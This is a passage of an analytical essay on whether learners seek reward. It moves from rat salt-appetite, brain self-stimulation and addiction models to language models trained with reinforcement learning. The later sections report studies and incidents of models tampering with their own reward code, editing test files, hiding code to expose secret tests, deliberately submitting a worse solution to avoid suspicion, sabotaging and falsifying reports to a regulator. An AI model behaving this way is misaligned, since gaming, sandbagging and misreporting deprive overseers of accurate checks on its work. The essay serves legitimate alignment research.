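Byrnes also suggests why the rats gnawed a lever that had never given them anything. When the inborn part receives a prediction of salt during a shortage, it encourages whatever the rat is thinking about, which is the lever that has just appeared. A 1983 experiment supports this idea. Some rats had to press a lever for salt water but got plain water without pressing, and for others it was the reverse. When they became short of salt, both groups pressed equally often, and they pressed more if they had tasted more salt in the box. Their need for salt had apparently made them keener to act in general, without directing them to the action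 that had produced salt.

Byrnes admits that the conflicting experiments differed in more than timing, since one used salt and the others used food or drink. But Robinson and Berridge note that rats in a new state of salt shortage have also failed to act to get salt until they tasted it again. This makes it less likely that salt is a special case, and more likely that the results depend on how directly the cue leads to the taste.

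### An inborn need and a familiar taste

The rats wanted something they had never found good, but they did not have to work out its value from nothing. They knew the taste from more than 50 squirts and had learned which lever came before it. The link between a shortage of salt and the appeal of saltiness was inborn, shaped by natural selection in earlier rats. In a comment on Byrnes's essay, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that the state the rats valued was new to them but resembled states earlier rats had been in.

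A new way of altering a reward signal need not have any such link. Suppose the cleaning robot keeps one stored value for clean rooms and another for the number in its reward register, and chooses by their weighted sum. If it has never pressed the button, its register value for "press" is 0. Raising the weight on the register from 0 to 1, or to 1,000, leaves the register's contribution to the sum at 0.

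A closer parallel to the rats is a robot that pressed the button many times while the weight on the register was 0. The number 10 appeared after each press, so the robot stored register values of 10 for "press" and 9 for "panel", but pressing never counted as rewarding. If a designer then changes the weight to 1, the robot will go to the panel in the next episode. As with the successor representation, this works only because the robot has pressed the button before.

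A robot that had never pressed the button would be more like a rat facing the third lever. That lever had never been followed by salt, and the rats kept ignoring it however much they needed salt.

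## Brain stimulation and drugs as direct routes to reward

The rats in the salt experiment could benefit from wanting salt only if they got some. Electrodes and drugs are closer to the robot's button, because they act on the brain's reward system without food, water or any other ordinary reward.

### Rats that stimulated their own brains

James Olds and Peter Milner found the effect by accident. Olds was giving a rat brief shocks to the brain as it wandered around an open field. According to the National Academy of Sciences memoir *James Olds* (1999), he noticed that the rat kept returning to where it had last been shocked. The electrode had missed its target and landed in a different nerve pathway.

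In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, Olds and Milner (1954) let rats control the current with a lever. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* reports that during a three-hour period, each press sent current to an electrode in the rat's brain, and in a further 30 minutes the lever did nothing. Olds and Milner counted the 30-second intervals with at least one press. With electrodes in the septal area, near the middle of the brain, rats responded more than 75% of the time with the current on and less than 22% with it off, according to SimpleStudy's revision notes, *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*. At some other sites the current made no difference, and at a few the rats avoided it.

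Later work mapped these sites in more detail. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reports a rough sample of 76 points, of which 36 made rats stimulate themselves repeatedly and 11 made them avoid the current. The rate depended heavily on the site:

| Electrode site | Presses per hour |
|---|---|
| tegmentum, in the midbrain | up to 7,000 |
| back of the hypothalamus | about 5,000 |
| preoptic area, just in front of the hypothalamus | about 3,000 |
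| front of the hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
| front of the forebrain | about 200 |

Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus pressed a lever for a day or more without sleeping. Rats also crossed an electrified grid to reach the next lever, enduring much stronger foot shocks than rats that had gone a day without food would endure to reach a meal.

The rats in Olds's experiment found the current by accident. The pedal was below the box's only opening, so a rat looking out stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour, even when it was disconnected. When the pedal was connected, one of these steps delivered the first stimulation. The rat then sniffed in every corner and handled whatever was in its way until it stepped on the pedal again. After two or three presses, it stopped wandering and pressed once or twice a second. The cleaning robot would follow much the same course if it came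 across its button while exploring.

It is harder to say whether the rats then pressed from stored values or because they expected the current. When the experimenter switched it off, a rat pressed about seven times and went to sleep, Olds recalled in a 1956 article quoted in HedWeb's *James Olds*. One free shock was enough to start the rat pressing again. A stored value that halves with each unrewarded press would be below 1% of its original level after seven presses, but a planner might also conclude from seven failures that the pedal no longer worked.

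Olds thought a maze experiment showed that rats were pursuing a goal. The rats ran through the maze to a pedal that gave them brain stimulation. Their first run of the day took over 100 seconds on the first day, about 50 on the second, 30 on the third and 12 on the fourth. No rat had received any current that day before its first run, which rules out a momentary compulsion caused by a recent shock. But stored values would also last overnight and could guide a rat through a maze one turn at a time.

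More recent experiments target dopamine neurons. Researchers make these neurons sensitive to light and let a mouse switch the light on. The review *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* (2023) reports that mice learned to press a lever for this stimulation, and that some kept pressing when each stimulation came with a foot shock.

### A patient with a dial

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman who could adjust the current to a stimulating electrode in her right thalamus, a region deep in the brain. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the account. At the worst point she used the stimulator all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic ulcer on the finger that turned the dial, and she often tampered with the device to get a stronger current. At times she begged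 for help limiting her access, but each time she soon demanded the stimulator back.

Portenoy and colleagues conclude from one case that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation. A single case can show that this happens, but not how often it happens or which patients are at risk. It also doesn't show whether the patient would have wanted the stimulation before she first felt it.

Her behaviour does not fit either system neatly. Turning a dial all day could be a habit, but modifying the device to get a stronger current suggests that she predicted what the change would do. She also asked for help, which a planner that scored only the reward signal would have had no reason to do. This suggests that she judged her future use by other values, such as her health and family, and wanted to prevent it.

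The woman's stimulation may have been pleasurable, but a high rate of pressing does not prove pleasure. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* reports on two patients who stimulated some brain regions very often for reasons other than pleasure. In people, then, the signal that strengthens an action may not match the feeling the action produces, as Turner suspected in the pizza example.

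### A prediction error that learning cannot cancel

A stored value normally stops changing once it matches the reward, but Redish proposes in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004) that addictive drugs prevent this. The theory starts from the prediction error δ, the difference between received and expected reward, which dopamine may signal. In the monkey recordings that made this idea famous, 55 to 80% of dopamine neurons fired more after an unexpected reward and did not respond to an expected one, according to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (2026).

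Cocaine raises dopamine chemically, however well the user predicted its effects. Redish represents this as an extra amount D that learning cannot remove. If nothing of value follows the reward and there is no delay, the rules for an action with stored value V are:

Ordinary reward: δ = r − V

Drug: δ = the larger of (r − V + D) and D

Update in both cases: V ← V + α · δ

Suppose r is 1, D is 0.5, the learning rate α is 0.5 and V starts at 0. On the first use of the drug, the error is 1 − 0 + 0.5 = 1.5, so V rises to 0.75. On the second, the error is 1 − 0.75 + 0.5 = 0.75, so V rises to 1.125. On the third, the same calculation gives 1 − 1.125 + 0.5 = 0.375, but the error cannot fall below D, so it is 0.5 and V rises to 1.375.

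| Experience | Ordinary reward: error | Ordinary reward: new value | Drug: error | Drug: new value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.125 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 1.375 |

The value of the ordinary reward levels off at 1. Each further use of the drug adds 0.25 to its value, so after ten uses it is 3.125 and still rising. The drug's value keeps rising because of the rule that the error can never fall below D. Without that rule, it would settle at 1.5, and the drug would act like a somewhat larger ordinary reward.

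Redish's simulations used a D of only 0.025, so the drug began as an ordinary reward and the learners gradually came to favor it over others. They still chose a competing reward if it was large enough, but the size required grew with their experience of the drug. Higher costs also reduced drug use less than they reduced the pursuit of natural rewards.

The robot's button is a milder case because its stored value stops at 10, an accurate estimate of the signal that pressing brings. The drug's stored value keeps rising after it exceeds any reward the user receives. A planner that predicted the reward correctly would score the drug at 1, so in Redish's model stored values lead to more drug use than accurate planning would. This happens only after the first dose, because until then V is 0 and D has no effect.

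Redish thought it highly unlikely that values would rise without limit in reality, because the brain adapts to drugs. In a modified simulation, each dose made dopamine 1% less effective, leaving about 37% of the effect after 100 doses. All values stayed finite, and the results were otherwise similar. Redish also pointed out that addicts find drugs in very flexible ways, so an "action" in the model need not be a fixed movement. That makes the model more realistic, but it doesn't explain how someone with only a stored value works out a new way to get the drug.

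### Does a drug block learning about new cues?

A cue that already predicts an ordinary reward can block learning about a second cue. But with a drug, the error never falls below D, so in the example above the second cue would still gain 0.25 every time. Redish therefore predicted that blocking would not occur with cocaine.

In an experiment by Panlilio and colleagues, cited by Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014) in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, a cue for cocaine blocked learning about a new cue. This result counts directly against the model's prediction for cocaine, the drug it was built on. Jaffe and colleagues suggest that cocaine may be the wrong drug for the test because it slows the removal of dopamine and can reduce the firing of dopamine neurons, whereas nicotine increases the short bursts of firing that are supposed to carry the prediction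 error.

They therefore tested nicotine and food in 134 rats. For ten days, some rats received their reward together with a light or a tone, while others received the two at separate times. For four more days, every group received the reward with a new cue. The rats could then press either a lever that turned on the new cue or one that did nothing. If they had learned nothing about the new cue, they should have pressed the two levers about equally often.

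| Reward | An earlier cue already predicted it | Presses on the lever for the new cue |
|---|---|---|
| food | no | 69% |
| food | yes | 59% |
| nicotine | no | 55% |
| nicotine | yes | 57% |

The earlier cue reduced learning about the new one when the reward was food, but not when it was nicotine. Jaffe and colleagues conclude that nicotine resists blocking, but the evidence is weak because the difference between the two rewards was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Neither nicotine group clearly preferred the new cue, so there may have been no learning to block. In a separate analysis, the rats that had responded most to the first nicotine cue did press more for the new one, but there were only seven of them.

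Direct stimulation of dopamine neurons gives the model better support. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* (2019) reports that it can teach animals to press a lever, and can make them learn about a cue when that learning would otherwise have been blocked. But this learning might not add to a stored value. In three experiments, *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) found that rats given a burst of dopamine after a cue learned which event the cue predicted, but the burst did not give the cue value. If drugs work this way too, they might strengthen the user's predictions about how to get the drug, and a planner could use those predictions.

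The effort that animals make for cocaine can also overstate how much they value it. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* (2010) describes an experiment in which rats had to press a lever more and more times for each reward. When the experimenters added a ten-minute wait after each dose, the rats worked much less for cocaine, about as much as for sweetened water, while their work for sweetened water did not change. The wait gave the drug's stimulant effect time to wear off, so that effect, rather than a very high stored value, probably caused some of the earlier effort.

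### Drug use as habit and as choice

Redish's model is one version of the view that addiction turns drug use into a habit and, in some accounts, eventually into a compulsion that bad experiences of the drug cannot weaken. Hogarth (2020) argues instead, in *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect*, that most addicted people use drugs because they expect a lot from them, especially when they feel bad.

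The best evidence for habit comes from animals. In four studies, rats or other animals learned one action for a drug and another for food. After the experimenters devalued both rewards, the animals worked less for the food but no less for the drug. Hogarth accepts these results but doubts that they apply to people. Animals' drug-seeking usually stays sensitive to the drug's value when they have two levers for different rewards in the same session. It also becomes sensitive again as soon as pressing delivers the devalued drug. Both conditions usually hold for people outside a laboratory, who nearly always have other things to do and whose drug-seeking usually produces the drug.

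In experiments where smokers chose between points for tobacco and points for chocolate, they chose tobacco less often after smoking their fill, using a nicotine spray or reading health warnings, even though the test gave them no new experience of the reward. In another experiment, smokers who had just smoked their fill listened to material designed to lower their mood, and those whose mood worsened chose tobacco more often than before. A single stored value for choosing tobacco could not change this quickly in either direction. Separate stored values with adjustable weights, like those Millidge and colleagues proposed for salt, could explain the effect of smoking or mood, but a written health warning almost certainly works through a prediction.

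Hogarth counts 11 devaluation tests of the habit theory in drug users. Eight found no sign that drug users, or more dependent users, relied more on habit. In the other three, the people who seemed to act from habit also knew less about how the task worked, so they may have been confused or uninterested. Tests using the two-step game gave similar results. Four of nine favoured habit, but none checked what the players understood.

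Only three of the 11 tests involved choices about a drug, and all three studied young adult smokers. The other eight measured choices about food, drinks, electric shocks or points. They are good evidence that addiction does not make people habitual in general, but they cannot show whether someone with a severe heroin addiction looks for heroin out of habit.

The dispute has continued, but it is now less about whether drug habits exist than about how much of addiction they explain. *Does compulsion explain addiction?* (Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues, 2024) argues that the definition of compulsion used in animal experiments misses much of what doctors see in patients. *Defending and defining compulsive behaviour in addiction* (Ersche, 2024) replies that Heinz and colleagues stress the differences between addiction and obsessive-compulsive disorder and leave out the similarities. For example,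 they contrast the pleasure of alcohol with the relief from anxiety that compulsive rituals bring, but Ersche points out that some compulsions, such as hoarding, are rewarding too. Ersche also notes that they do not deny that addicted people have habits. *Habitual Drug Intake Is Hard to Change* (Heinz and colleagues, 2025) repeats the objection to defining compulsion mainly from animal experiments.

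Both kinds of control can probably keep drug use going. Someone might light a cigarette without thinking and also plan a trip across town to buy more. So once the robot has learned to press the button, removing its planner or clearing its stored values might not be enough to stop it.

### People who have never used the drug

Many people believe that heroin would feel very good but never try it. They seem to be planners who can predict a large reward and still turn it down. Whether this suggests that planning does not lead to reward-seeking depends on why they turn it down, and there are at least four possible reasons.

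Suppose the feeling is worth 10 to a person who fully counts it, and the money and trouble of getting the drug subtract 2. If one person also expects a harm of 2 at every later step, that harm totals 2 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 18 with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Person | Predicted value of the feeling | Cost | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| expects harm | 10 | 2 | 18 | −10 |
| does not value the feeling | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
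| imagines the feeling only weakly | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| has no access | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

The person who expects harm may be a signal-maximising planner who looks far enough ahead. This person would take a harmless version of the drug, because it would raise the total to 8. The person who does not value the feeling is like a current-reward planner whose reward function counts friends, work and health but not a drug-induced high. This person would refuse the harmless version too.

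Weak imagination can also keep a person from seeking the drug. The person may know as a fact that it feels wonderful, while the part of the brain that scores plans has never learned to give that fact much weight, as with the child in the candy example from *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. A better prediction could change this person's choice, which is why Byrnes and Herd disagree about what more capable planners would do. A person who only lacks access, by contrast, already wants the drug and would take it if offered.

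The first three people would refuse the drug if someone offered it, and the fourth never gets the chance, so all four abstain and their behavior looks the same. A learner with no planner would also have a stored value of 0 for the drug and no reason to look for it. Asking people why they abstain would help, but most would probably mention harm, whether or not it was their actual reason. In real people the reasons also overlap, since someone may fear addiction because it would change what they care about.

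Giving people a dose would not cleanly separate the reasons either. Someone who had imagined the feeling too weakly might then want more, but so might someone who had not valued the feeling before, because the dose itself can train stored values and change what a person wants.

The first use of a drug is just as hard to interpret. A person who tries it after hearing how good it feels may be pursuing a reward they have only predicted, which a pure table learner could not do. But they may also want to please friends, satisfy curiosity or escape distress.

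## Planning learned inside model-free training

Policy gradients train a robot only by making actions that led to high reward more likely. The designer does not supply a model of the world or a planner. But the network that chooses the actions may have millions of parameters, and predicting what an action would lead to is a good way to choose one. Model-free training could therefore produce a network that plans.

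### A network that switches without training

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who writes about AI, raises this objection to Turner's argument about policy gradients. Gwern's example, from the neuroscientist Matthew Botvinick, is a choice between two levers, or "arms", only one of which gives a reward.

A network with no memory and no input can only learn a fixed preference. If REINFORCE trains it while only the left arm gives reward, it learns to choose left. If someone then stops the training and moves the reward to the right arm, the network keeps choosing left. Restarting the training helps only slowly. In the simple form of REINFORCE, an unrewarded choice doesn't change the network, so one that chooses left 99% of the time would need 100 choices on average to get its first reward from the right arm.

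A recurrent network carries information from one step to the next. Gwern imagines training one with the same rule while also giving it its past rewards as input. After the two arms swap rewards, the network picks the wrong arm perhaps five times, gets nothing, and then abruptly switches to the other, even though its weights are frozen.

Gwern's explanation is that the network has learned to weigh the evidence for a swap. Suppose the good arm gives a reward 80% of the time, the bad arm gives one 20% of the time, and there is initially a 1 in 1,000 chance that the arms have just swapped. A failure on the arm that had been good is four times as likely if they have swapped, so each consecutive failure multiplies the odds of a swap by 4.

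| Failures in a row | Probability of a swap |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 6% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 5 | 51% |

A network that tracked these odds would change arms after the fifth failure. REINFORCE does not represent swaps, but it can train a network to track them because doing so brings more reward. The training has to include swaps, though. If the left arm always gave a reward, a memory of past rewards would be useless and the network might never learn to use it.

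Fast switching doesn't prove that a network has a model. Gwern points out that the recurrent network could be replaced by a very simple rule that repeats the last choice if past rewards add up to more than 5 and otherwise switches. A network with an extra input showing which arm gives the reward would be more impressive. It could learn to use that input to change arms without a single failure, much as a planner could press the button after reading the wiring diagram.

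The cleaning robot could become a learner of this type if its designers trained it with REINFORCE in thousands of houses, each rewarding a different chore, and let it see its rewards. It would learn to try several things in each house and repeat whatever earned a reward. Suppose the designers then freeze its weights and put it in the house with the panel. It presses the button as one more thing to try, sees a reward of 10, and goes back to the panel in the next episode. The table learner needed two trips before it preferred the panel, but this robot needs only one. Freezing its weights does not prevent this because it now learns through its memory.

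Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues trained recurrent networks this way in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (2016). The networks received their last action and reward as inputs, and could then learn new two-armed bandit problems with their weights fixed. One network also played the two-step game from research on habits, and its choices looked like a planner's even though it was trained with a model-free method. In *Prefrontal Cortex as a Meta-Reinforcement Learning System* (2018), they proposed that dopamine trains the human prefrontal cortex in a similar way. But a caching learner can sometimes make the same choices as a planner, so stronger evidence of planning has to come from inside the network.

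### Plans inside a Sokoban player

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for such evidence in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. Looking ahead helps because one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

The recurrent network had three layers and performed three rounds of internal computation before each move. It learned from 250 million steps of play without an explicit model or search procedure. Earlier research had found that networks of this design outperform MuZero at Sokoban and solve more levels when given extra time to compute.

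Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. To look for plans, they used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a particular fact from a network's activity. Their probes tried to answer two questions about each square:

- From which direction will the player next step onto this square, if it ever does?
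- In which direction will the player next push a box off this square, if it ever does?

The probes' correct answers depend on what the player does later in the level. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. Each main probe received only the 32 numbers that a layer stored for one square, but it predicted the future moves far better than a similar probe given only the board.

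Across the whole board, the probes' predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, with occasional gaps. Bush and colleagues saw some routes grow forward from a box and others backward from a target, and several could grow at once. Sometimes the network began with a short route that would not work and replaced it with a longer one. These replacements are their main evidence that the network evaluates its plans, but this evidence is less conclusive than the rest because it consists of selected examples.

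They also made the player stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation. The probes' predictions became more accurate over these rounds, as expected if the network was improving its plan.

To test whether the plans affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues changed them. A probe contains a pattern of activity for each possible answer. Adding the pattern for "never" to a square encourages the network to represent that it will not use that square. The team built levels with a short route and a long one, added "never" to squares on the short route, and added the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the player then solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels to test changes to the player's own route and 200 to test changes to a box's route.

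| Route changed | Layer | Success with the probes' patterns | Success with random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| player's | 1 | 95% | 34% |
| player's | 2 | 90% | 30% |
| player's | 3 | 99% | 28% |
| box's | 1 | 56% | 32% |
| box's | 2 | 73% | 31% |
| box's | 3 | 81% | 4% |

Success rates varied widely among the random patterns, but the probes' patterns worked better on average in every case. During training, the network began to benefit from extra computing time around the time the probes could decode its plans well. These results are strong evidence that model-free training produced a planner.

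It is less clear how often this happens. The network's internal layout matched the Sokoban board square by square, which probably made plans easier to learn and certainly easier to find. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a network with a different design and in a small version of Pac-Man, but leave open whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

The researchers found plans for steps and boxes. They did not look for a prediction of the reward signal, which would be hard to distinguish from a plan for the boxes in normal Sokoban because putting a box on a target brings reward. A level with an added tile that gives a large reward without moving any boxes could separate the two. A network that plans only to get boxes onto targets would not be expected to visit the tile. It might resemble a current-reward planner in this respect, even though nobody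 gave it an explicit reward function to plan with. Whether a network that has learned to plan will seek reward therefore depends on what it has learned to plan for.

### Learning about graders from text

The Sokoban player had no information about the program that produced its reward. A language model usually has some, because it first learns to predict text that can include papers on reinforcement learning, code for automatic graders and descriptions of ways to cheat them. Developers then often train it with policy gradients on tasks such as coding. By then the model may be able to describe how to tamper with a grader, even though it has never tried to.

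This knowledge makes a first attempt much more likely. Suppose a way of cheating takes 20 tokens of code (a token is a word or part of a word). A network choosing at random from 100,000 tokens would write those 20 with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A model that had read about the method might write them once in 10,000 attempts. In a training run of a million attempts, it would produce about 100 examples for the training rule to reinforce. The model would not need to want reward before its first attempt, just as the robot does not need to want the 10 when it first presses the button by accident.

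In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) deliberately gave a model this kind of knowledge, using documents or prompts to teach it ways to cheat. They then trained it on coding tasks that the AI company Anthropic uses to train its own models. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to cooperate with malicious actors and attempted sabotage, including in the code for the study itself. MacDiarmid and colleagues say the cheating is unsurprising, but the sabotage shows that rewarding one kind of action can also lead to very different ones.

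An earlier study, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) by Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, found that the effects could extend to reward tampering. They trained language models on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious misbehaviour, from flattery to altering a checklist. Afterwards, in rare cases, the models rewrote the code that computed their own reward, although no earlier task had trained them to do this. The tasks were artificial, but this is an example of a model-free training rule leading to tampering that the learner had never tried. It does not prove that the models planned to get reward, because a general habit of editing whatever checks the work might explain the tampering, much as experience with the dishwasher could make the robot overrate the panel's button.

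### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Knowledge from text could also affect a model's choices directly, without a rewarded first attempt. Højmark and colleagues' experiment on OpenAI's o3 tests this. In it, a late version of the model kept or broke a promise depending on what it had read about its grader. The method is somewhat like a revaluation experiment with rats. Outside the task, the researchers changed what the model believed about reward, and then they watched its behaviour without rewarding either choice.

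Højmark and colleagues wrote documents in which the model's grader favored one thing and another authority favored the opposite. The other authority was the model's users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a comparison they expected to matter little, European Union law. They included this conflict because a model aiming to please users, if taught only that its grader likes a certain style of code, might infer that users like the style too and adopt it for that reason. In early tests, models did make inferences of this sort.

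Most of the tests used three choices of coding style that have no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. About 4,600 invented documents, including memos, news articles and training manuals, described each authority's preference, so a pair of opposing preferences had about 9,200. The documents never showed a model acting on a preference, so that the model could not just imitate an example. Højmark and colleagues tested four versions of o3, from early to late in the training run. They made 36 fine-tuned copies of each version, to cover six pairs of authorities, three choices of style and two opposite sets of preferences.

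They measured how far a pair of copies differed by the gap in log-odds:

gap = log(p / (1 − p)) − log(q / (1 − q))

Here p is how often the model uses a style when the grader prefers it, and q is how often it does so when the other authority prefers it. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference more than the other authority's. Log-odds are useful because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move. The late version's promise-breaking rates of 87% and 9% give a gap of about 4.2, and the earlier version's rates of 40% and 24% give about 0.7.

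Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy had been trained to please. But on three other sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. They think this copy had learned its role poorly, and the original model already leaned towards the grader. The result is still a reason to trust changes in the gap more than its exact size.

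On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, o3's gap in favour of the grader grew over the training run, whichever authority the grader opposed. The increase was clear in two of the four main sets and mixed in the other two. The gaps between users, leadership and EU law changed much less, so the later versions had not just become more responsive to any authority in the documents. The honesty result also held in a second test, where the model could complete its task only by falsifying reports to a regulator. The model's beliefs about the grader had little effect on the early version but a large effect on the late one.

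### Other explanations for the o3 results

Later versions of o3 might absorb documents better, or they might reason for longer and so have more chances to remember them. Højmark and colleagues examined these and other explanations and found that none adequately accounted for the trend. The other gaps changed only slightly, which supports their conclusion, since better memory should have affected those pairs too.

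The model may remember only one side of the conflict. In one transcript, a late version recalled that the grader wanted single quotation marks but did not mention that the leadership wanted double ones. It used single marks, which the measure counted as siding with the grader. If later versions think about graders more often while coding, they might also remember the grader's wishes more often. The trend would then partly reflect what the model recalls rather than which authority it prefers. This problem affects the promise test less, because in another transcript the model recalled both sets of wishes and still broke its promise.

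The 87% figure is close to how often the late version broke its promise before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finished tasks hardly changed its behaviour. Learning that the grader rewards honesty brought the rate down to 9%. The late version apparently broke promises by default and mostly stopped when it believed that the grader would disapprove. This still supports the claim that beliefs about the grader drive its behaviour, but not the claim that the documents led an honest model to lie.

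Some models also recognise tests like these. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user. A capable reward-seeker might do the same if it thought the real grader wanted it to put users first.

The main reason for caution is that the evidence of an increase comes from one training run. vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and did not find the effect. The test used Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this type of training. Olmo's training might have been too short or too narrow to produce the effect, or the documents might have worked less well, since Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their method many times before it gave reliable results. On present evidence, reinforcement learning can make a language model more sensitive to what its grader rewards,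 but it does not always.

The model could not alter its grader in any of these tests. A model that uses single quotation marks to please a grader is seeking reward without tampering with anything. These results are therefore evidence about what models aim for, while the study by Denison and colleagues is mainly evidence about tampering.

### Cheating on a task and aiming at reward

A model can cheat without aiming at reward, and it can aim at reward without cheating. Four ways of handling a coding task show the difference:

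| What the model does | Why | Cheats? | Aims at reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixes the program | it wants the program to work | no | no |
| fixes the program in the grader's favourite style | it believes the grader will score it higher | no | yes |
| skips a difficult test | skipping tests has become a habit | yes | no |
| rewrites the test file | it believes the tests decide its reward | yes | yes |

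Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, trained two models that help to separate these cases. One was gpt-oss-120b and the other was Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model. Redwood rewarded them for code that passed automatic tests, without checking how they achieved this, and both learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues then measured how strongly each model followed the grader's preference in one of the style choices. The table gives the average shift in percentage points, over all three opposing authorities:

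| Model | Before training to cheat | After training to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 15 |

Both models cheated in the same way, but only gpt-oss-120b came to follow the grader's preferences closely. Redwood had independently noticed that this model talked more openly about reward. The documents never mentioned test files, so training had taught gpt-oss-120b something broader than one trick. Kimi may have learned mostly the trick, although documents about OpenAI's grader and leadership were probably less relevant to a model from another company.

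Editing the tests is closer to tampering than writing the expected answers into a program is, because it changes the rule that produces the reward. But a model could edit test files out of habit, so even these edits do not show what the model is aiming for.

The behaviour of released models is similarly hard to interpret. During an evaluation by the research organisation METR, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, once gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score would look suspicious. The second case is better evidence of planning, because the model gave up part of a high score to avoid an outcome it had predicted. It may have wanted to avoid getting caught to protect its reward, or for some other reason. Redwood Research's *Risk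 from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the cheating of current models as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like the behaviour of a system that wants to do well in training and evaluations.

Evidence from inside a model can help here, as it did with Sokoban. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents tasks differently depending on how easy they are to cheat on. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of a grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. This shows that the representation affects the model's behaviour, but not that the model uses it to compare possible futures, which is what Bush and colleagues tried to establish for the Sokoban player.

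### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies how a trait can spread during training even though nobody rewards it directly. It uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe natural selection. In a simple case, where training repeats each of a model's answers in proportion to its reward, the equation for a trait that an answer either has or lacks is:

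change in share = share × (1 − share) × extra reward / average reward

Suppose that in 20% of its answers a model reasons about what the grader will reward, and that these answers receive an average reward of 0.8, while the others receive 0.5. The difference is 0.3 and the overall average is 0.56, so the share of answers with this reasoning rises by 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 / 0.56, or about 0.09, to 29%. The reasoning becomes more common even though the grader rewarded only the better answers that came with it.

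If the share is 0, the change is 0 too, however much reward the trait would bring. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* makes the same point with a simulated table-based policy trained with GRPO, a common policy-gradient method for language models. An unrewarded trait became more common when it appeared with better actions and less common when it appeared with worse ones, but a trait that no action displayed could not change in frequency.

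This applies the first premise to traits. But the premise protects a language model less than it protects a table of stored values, because reasoning about the grader and tampering with the grader are different traits. A model can practise the reasoning on thousands of ordinary tasks where tampering is impossible. If the reasoning becomes common, the model can apply it the first time it has a way to tamper, even though it never tampered during training.

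The variety of the training tasks may determine whether this reasoning becomes common. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, present a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures, possibly including variety, make a trait spread.

Suppose each environment has its own trick that earns extra reward, and the model finds it in 1% of attempts. Reasoning about the grader works in every environment and earns the same extra reward, but the model does it in only 0.01% of attempts. The training run has a million attempts, divided equally among the environments.

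| Number of environments | Examples of each trick | Examples of reasoning about the grader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 |

With one environment, the trick gets 100 times as much reinforcement as the reasoning, but with 1,000 environments each trick gets only a tenth as much as the reasoning, because the model has to learn every trick separately. If the reasoning were ten times rarer at the start, it would need ten times as many environments to get as much reinforcement as each trick. *Physics of RL* finds a similar trade-off in a toy model. The rarer reward-seeking is at first, the more varied the training has to be before it dominates, and the boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

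The calculation assumes that what a model learns about the grader in one environment carries over fully to the others. If a model learned separately to think about the grader of a chess task and the grader of a coding task, the advantage would disappear. The calculation also assumes that reasoning about graders works as well as the tricks from the start. A model that is bad at predicting what graders will reward would gain less from trying, though it might improve faster with practice than a model that never thought about graders.

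Sincerely trying to do what the developers intended is also a strategy that works on every task, and it would earn as much reward as reward-seeking wherever the grader rewarded the intended behaviour. Varied training favours reward-seeking over this alternative only where graders make mistakes that a reward-seeker can exploit, or where the reward-seeker is better at guessing what graders want.

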